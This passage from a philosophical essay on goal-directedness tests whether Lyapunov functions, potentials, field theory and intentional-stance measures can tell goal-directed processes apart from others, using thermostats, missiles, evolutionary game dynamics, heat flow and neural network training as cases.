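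The thermostat is an easier case. A radiator stays hot after the boiler switches off, so the room warms past 20 degrees, cools, and misses by less the next time. Closeness to 20 degrees therefore falls during each overshoot. Let $x$ be the number of degrees above 20 and $h$ the rate at which the room is warming. In suitable units, a simple model is

$$\dot x = h, \qquad \dot h = -x - h$$

The rate of warming affects what the temperature does next, so it belongs in the state, as velocity did in training with momentum. The quantity

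$$V = -\left(\tfrac32x^2 + xh + h^2\right)$$

then rises at the rate $x^2 + h^2$, so it is a strict Lyapunov function. The cost is that $V$ isn't simply closeness to 20 degrees. A room at exactly 20 degrees that is warming by one degree per unit of time has a $V$ of $-1$, while a steady room that is half a degree too cold has a $V$ of about $-0.38$.

Some thermostats turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so the temperature keeps moving up and down between those limits. We can still use closeness to this range as the rising quantity, but it stays constant while the temperature is within the range, like the heart's $V$ during a normal beat.

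The missile is a harder case. Suppose a plane flies in a circle of radius 500 metres, and a missile with 80% of the plane's speed always points straight at it. The missile settles into a circle of radius 400 metres, where its distance from the plane stays at 300 metres instead of falling. The distance may have grown before that, because the plane pulls ahead whenever it flies directly away from the missile.

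A camera that turned with the plane would show the missile spiralling in to a fixed point, so some function rises as the missile moves, at least if it starts near that point. But this function measures closeness to a position 300 metres from the plane, which is not where the missile was designed to go.

A more natural defence is that the missile would get steadily closer if the plane stood still. But a similar defence works for cycling populations. If we hold every type's fitness constant, selection always raises mean fitness, even in rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes. To accept the defence only for the missile, we need a relevant difference between the two cases. One candidate is that the plane would circle whether or not the missile followed it, whereas changes in the population's mix of types change their fitnesses.

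A cycle in one quantity may also keep another steady. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down every day. Wright took their goal to be constant light, and noted that experiments with artificial light can test this. The plankton's depth cycles, but the light around them changes much less. If we rank states by light instead of depth, the movement is a series of corrections. We should therefore check what else a cycle affects before concluding that the process has no goal.

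### Whether staying on the cycle is a goal of selection

If a heart can have the goal of keeping its rhythm, perhaps selection can have the goal of keeping a population on its cycle. Persistence and plasticity give different answers for different populations, depending on what happens near the cycle:

| Population | After a small push off the cycle |
|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes | Stays on a neighbouring loop |
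| Griffin and Wu's game with meetings of three | Moves further from the loop |
| Akin's two-gene model | Returns to the loop |

Akin's population is the only one that corrects the disturbance, so it is the only one that "stay on the cycle" fits as well as it fits the heart. The side-blotched lizards probably don't belong with Akin's population, because they would settle at a steady mix if the weather didn't change. If selection has a goal in their case, that mix is a better candidate than the cycle.

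Many people would still hesitate to say that selection in Akin's model has a goal. A heart's rhythm keeps an animal alive, and selection would act against animals whose hearts lost it, whereas the population's cycle doesn't seem to benefit anyone. This difference is about what each cycle is for and how it came about. The two can still behave alike, and closeness to the loop can rise in both.

### A ball, a metal bar and mutual defection

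A ball released anywhere on the edge of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back there if pushed. Friction steadily reduces its energy. The ball therefore passes the tests of persistence and plasticity, but Ernest Nagel, who helped develop them, thought it absurd to call the ball goal-directed. He added a further condition, which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure".

The condition is roughly that the corrections must come from an independent mechanism rather than directly from a simple physical law. Nagel's example was an engine's governor, which closes a valve when the engine runs too fast. Somebody could jam the governor and leave the engine running, so the engine's speed at a given moment doesn't determine the valve's position. By contrast, the position of the ball in the bowl does determine the force that pushes it back.

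Natural selection seems closer to the ball. Fitter types spread because they leave more offspring, and we can't block the correction without changing reproduction. Training is closer to the engine, since separate code calculates the changes to the weights, and the network would still run if somebody deleted that code.

Training with momentum on a bowl-shaped loss moves the weights much as a ball rolls through thick fluid. Even if both followed the same path, only training would meet Nagel's condition. So we can't use a function of the state to determine whether a process meets the condition.

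McShea objects that the governor obeys natural laws too, and doubts that a principled line separates the two kinds of process. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023), he and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock accept that the ball is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple.

Heat in a metal bar is at least as awkward. Take three equal blocks in a row with temperatures $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose heat flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in temperature:

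$$\dot a = b - a, \qquad \dot b = a - 2b + c, \qquad \dot c = b - c$$

These arrows are the gradient of

$$V = -\tfrac12\left[(a-b)^2 + (b-c)^2\right]$$

under ordinary distance, so the bar has a potential without any special choice of metric. Blocks at 90, 30 and 0 degrees all end at 40. If somebody warms one end with a candle, the temperatures even out again, at a higher level. The bar meets the demand for a rising quantity better than most populations do, yet hardly anyone would say that it has a goal.

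Garcia-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that McShea's approach counts too many physical processes as goal-directed. He calls processes "terminal" if they end in greater entropy, and "targeted" if they use the same physical tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. Heat spreading through a bar is terminal, while an animal that burns food to stay warm is targeted. As expected, the heat spreading through the bar doesn't count as goal-directed under this distinction. But whether a process is terminal or targeted depends on what it does with energy, so we can't tell which it is from a rising quantity.

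Selection towards mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a third case. It climbs its potential, and any cooperators added later die out. We can't reject defection as a goal just because it leaves everyone worse off, since a torpedo has a goal even though that goal is bad for the ship. A better reason for doubt is that, once we know the payoffs, calling defection the goal of selection doesn't help us predict anything more. The same is true of the ball once we know the shape of the bowl.

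### What guides the process

McShea bases his view of the ball on his field theory, in which goal-directed things get their direction from a larger physical structure around them, called a field. Babcock and McShea describe dung beetles that roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it. The beetles steer by the Milky Way, and they got lost when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the night sky. A beetle needs its brain and legs, but it gets its direction from the sky, which is still there if the beetle wanders off course.

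The field can be inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it guides. Babcock and McShea cite experiments in which biologists cut the head and tail off a flatworm and changed the electrical state of the remaining piece. The worm grew a head at each end, and did so again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed.

Babcock and McShea count a wide range of things as fields, including the bank of a lake, which guides rain down to the water. They accept that this may look too permissive, but reply that the idea of a mechanism is just as permissive. They offer field theory as a claim about how goal-directed systems work, not as a definition of goal-directedness.

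Field theory doesn't require a potential. For example, a guard could follow painted arrows around a building and look for the nearest arrow whenever he lost his way. The arrows would be a stable field that guided him in a circle.

McShea treats an organism's surroundings as a field that guides its lineage, and he requires the field to change slowly compared with whatever it guides. On Aldabra, the conditions that favoured flightless rails lasted long enough for the birds to lose flight. Frequency-dependent selection is harder to fit in, because the surroundings include the other members of the population, so they change as it evolves.

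In the earlier hawk-dove game, hawks have an advantage of $1 - 2x$ over doves, where $x$ is the share of hawks. When hawks spread from 1% to 2% of the population, their advantage falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, so for a rare type the rest of the population is a fairly stable field. When hawks spread from 25% to 50%, their share also doubles, but their advantage falls from 0.5 to zero, so the field is now changing as fast as the population.

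Frequency-dependent selection seems to meet McShea's requirement only while the spreading type is rare. He could instead treat the payoffs as the field, since they stay the same throughout. That seems less faithful to his idea, because every process with a fixed rule would then meet the requirement, including rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes.

The requirement is also a reason to treat the missile and the cycling population differently. A plane that flies slowly compared with the missile is a nearly stable target, and the missile's movement doesn't change the plane's course. In adversarial training, each network's target moves because the other network is learning at a similar pace. AlphaStar's league came closer to a stable target because each new frozen copy changed only a small part of the set of opponents.

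### A function for every process

To count the heart and the guard as having goals, we had to weaken the requirement so that the quantity must rise only when the process is off course, rather than whenever it moves. Nearly every process has a quantity that meets this weaker requirement.

Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous flow on a compact space has a Lyapunov function that changes strictly in one direction outside the flow's chain recurrent set (Razvan, 2000, *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*). A compact space is, roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges, like the triangle of population shares. A state is chain recurrent if the process can return to it with the help of nudges, however small we require them to be.

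In *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, Norton (1995) illustrates the idea with two processes on a circle, each with resting points at the top and the bottom. In one, points on both sides move up to the top, so only the resting points are chain recurrent and Conley's function rises everywhere else.

In the other flow on the circle, every point moves anticlockwise until it reaches the top or the bottom. A tiny nudge past the top sends a point down the other side, and another past the bottom sends it back up to where it began. Every state is therefore chain recurrent, and Conley's function is constant around the whole circle, even though no moving point returns to its starting place without these nudges.

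For the heart, the chain recurrent states are the regular beat and the stopped heart, so closeness to the regular beat is a function of Conley's kind. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, small nudges can take the population from any loop to any other, so any such function has the same value everywhere.

Anyone who thinks a goal requires a rising quantity therefore faces a dilemma. If the quantity has to rise whenever the process moves, the heart and the guard have no goals. If it only has to rise outside the chain recurrent states, they can have goals, but so can every other process the theorem covers, except those in which all states are chain recurrent. This weaker requirement allows the hot bar to have a goal but not Norton's anticlockwise process, even though all the points in Norton's process come to rest.

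Even the strict demand is easy to meet if we can choose what to include in the state. If we include elapsed time, every process has a quantity that always rises. Under the earlier rule, something is part of the state only if it affects where the process goes next, which usually excludes elapsed time. But engineers often lower the learning rate as the number of completed steps grows, so that number belongs in the state. Like the earlier count of training stages, it rises however badly training goes.

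We can define another function for a noisy process that eventually spends a steady share of its time near each state. Let $p$ be the density of that distribution. Then $-\ln p$ is low where the process spends most of its time, so we can treat it as a landscape that the process tends to move down. But this may only restate where the process is usually found.

It can also hide circling. The earlier example of a circular ridge had the potential $\phi = -\tfrac14(r^2-1)^2$ and a slow rotation at a rate of 0.01. If we add random noise of strength $D$, the same in every direction, the steady density is

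$$p \propto e^{\phi/D}$$

The rotation doesn't appear in this formula, because it moves the process along lines of equal density. If the process went round the ridge 10,000 times as fast, $-\ln p$ would be the same.

Researchers who work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, use closely related quantities. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) write in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that the principle's supporters have discussed assigning mental states to nonliving physical systems since their earliest papers.

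### Which quantities should count

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out a problem for any measure of goal-directedness. Without some restriction, every pattern of behaviour maximises some function that could be tailored to it.

One restriction is to specify the quantity before finding out where the process goes. This excludes functions constructed from the end state. It allows the loss in training, since engineers choose it before they start, but it also allows elapsed time.

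Another option is to prefer simple quantities. MacDermott and colleagues describe work by Laurent Orseau and others that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is an agent with a goal, or that it is "just a device". Their method gives simpler goals a higher starting probability. A preference for simplicity excludes most tailored functions, but it doesn't exclude elapsed time, which is very simple and rises whatever the system does.

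A stricter requirement is that the quantity must still predict what happens after we intervene. If we tilt the bowl, the ball should go to the new lowest point. Mean fitness in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test. The earlier bonus for meeting a defector shifts the peak of mean fitness from all cooperators to all defectors without changing how the population evolves.

The test can also show that training isn't reducing the loss that its engineers wrote down. In the earlier example of Adam without memory, moving the data point from 10 to 100 changes the weight with the lowest squared error from 1 to 10, but training still ends with the weight at 0.

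| Quantity | Specified in advance | Simple | Predicts after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy of the ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evenness of heat in the bar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Potential in the prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean fitness in the prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elapsed time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Function tailored to the observed behaviour | No | Rarely | No |

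Together, the restrictions rule out the trivial quantities, but not the ones in the examples of the ball, the bar and mutual defection. The potential in the prisoner's dilemma barely meets the restrictions, because anyone who can calculate it from the payoffs can also calculate the arrows directly. So the restrictions keep the requirement of a rising quantity from being empty, but they don't make such a quantity sufficient for a goal.

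### Formal tests that don't need a potential

Recent formal work on goals has mostly started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance rather than from a rising quantity. Taking this stance means explaining what a system does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist studying a robot that receives signals and produces actions. The theorist invents an environment for the robot and a success signal that the robot may not be able to detect. If no other behaviour would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, the theorist can treat the robot as an agent whose goal is to succeed and whose beliefs match the environment.

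They prove that every system allows some interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the robot does, all behaviour is equally good. They also prove that a behaviour is the only best one for some goal and environment exactly when it involves no chance. For any such behaviour, the theorist can invent an environment in which the robot can no longer succeed once it deviates from that behaviour. In such an environment, a robot that drives in circles forever is uniquely rational, even though its position needn't have a potential or a Lyapunov function.

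McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations would rarely be useful, and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which interpretations are better. Their definition of success also suits some goals better than others, because some only have to be achieved once, like a torpedo hitting a ship, while others have to be sustained, like a heart beating.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also look at the system's internal states. They ask whether those states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs about hidden features of the environment, and whether the system's actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. This condition doesn't involve a potential either.

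MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. They represent the goal with a utility function that is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and they use whichever of these behaviours best predicts the mouse. The score is the improvement over guessing at random:

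$$(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese and one that always ran away from it would both score 0.69, because the measure counts perfect avoidance as equally strong evidence that the cheese matters as perfect pursuit.

A system always scores zero for a utility function it can't affect, so elapsed time can't count as its goal. Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents that had to reach a target on a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target, the score of the best behaviour fell, because more behaviours would have succeeded.

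The ball in the bowl still scores well if we treat the direction it rolls as its choice, because the measure compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, not with a physical explanation.

To apply the measure to a cycle, suppose a population moves from mostly A to mostly B, then to mostly C and back to mostly A, and treat each move as a choice among the three mixes, including the current one. If the utility depends only on the mix and is the same at every step, the best choice is the same wherever the population starts. But over a full cycle the population moves to each mix equally often, so no such utility function predicts its moves better than giving each mix a probability of one third, and the score is zero. A population that always moved to mostly C would score $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, for each move.

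This is close to the four-line argument, since a goal that only ranks the mixes can't explain why the population keeps moving between them. But a guard who visits four doors in turn can score highly. Suppose his utility falls as the longest time any door has gone unchecked increases. At each step, he does best by going to the door he has neglected longest, so he keeps walking the same round. On a long patrol, his score approaches the maximum of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, per move. His utility doesn't rise as he walks, because the longest wait is the same after every visit.

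If we recorded only which door he was at, he would score zero too. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and an intervention can help with that choice here. If someone else checks the next door for him and he skips it, the waiting times affect what he does. If he goes there anyway, he may only be following a route. In the replicator equation with fixed payoffs, only the mix affects where the population goes next, so there is no counterpart to the neglected doors.
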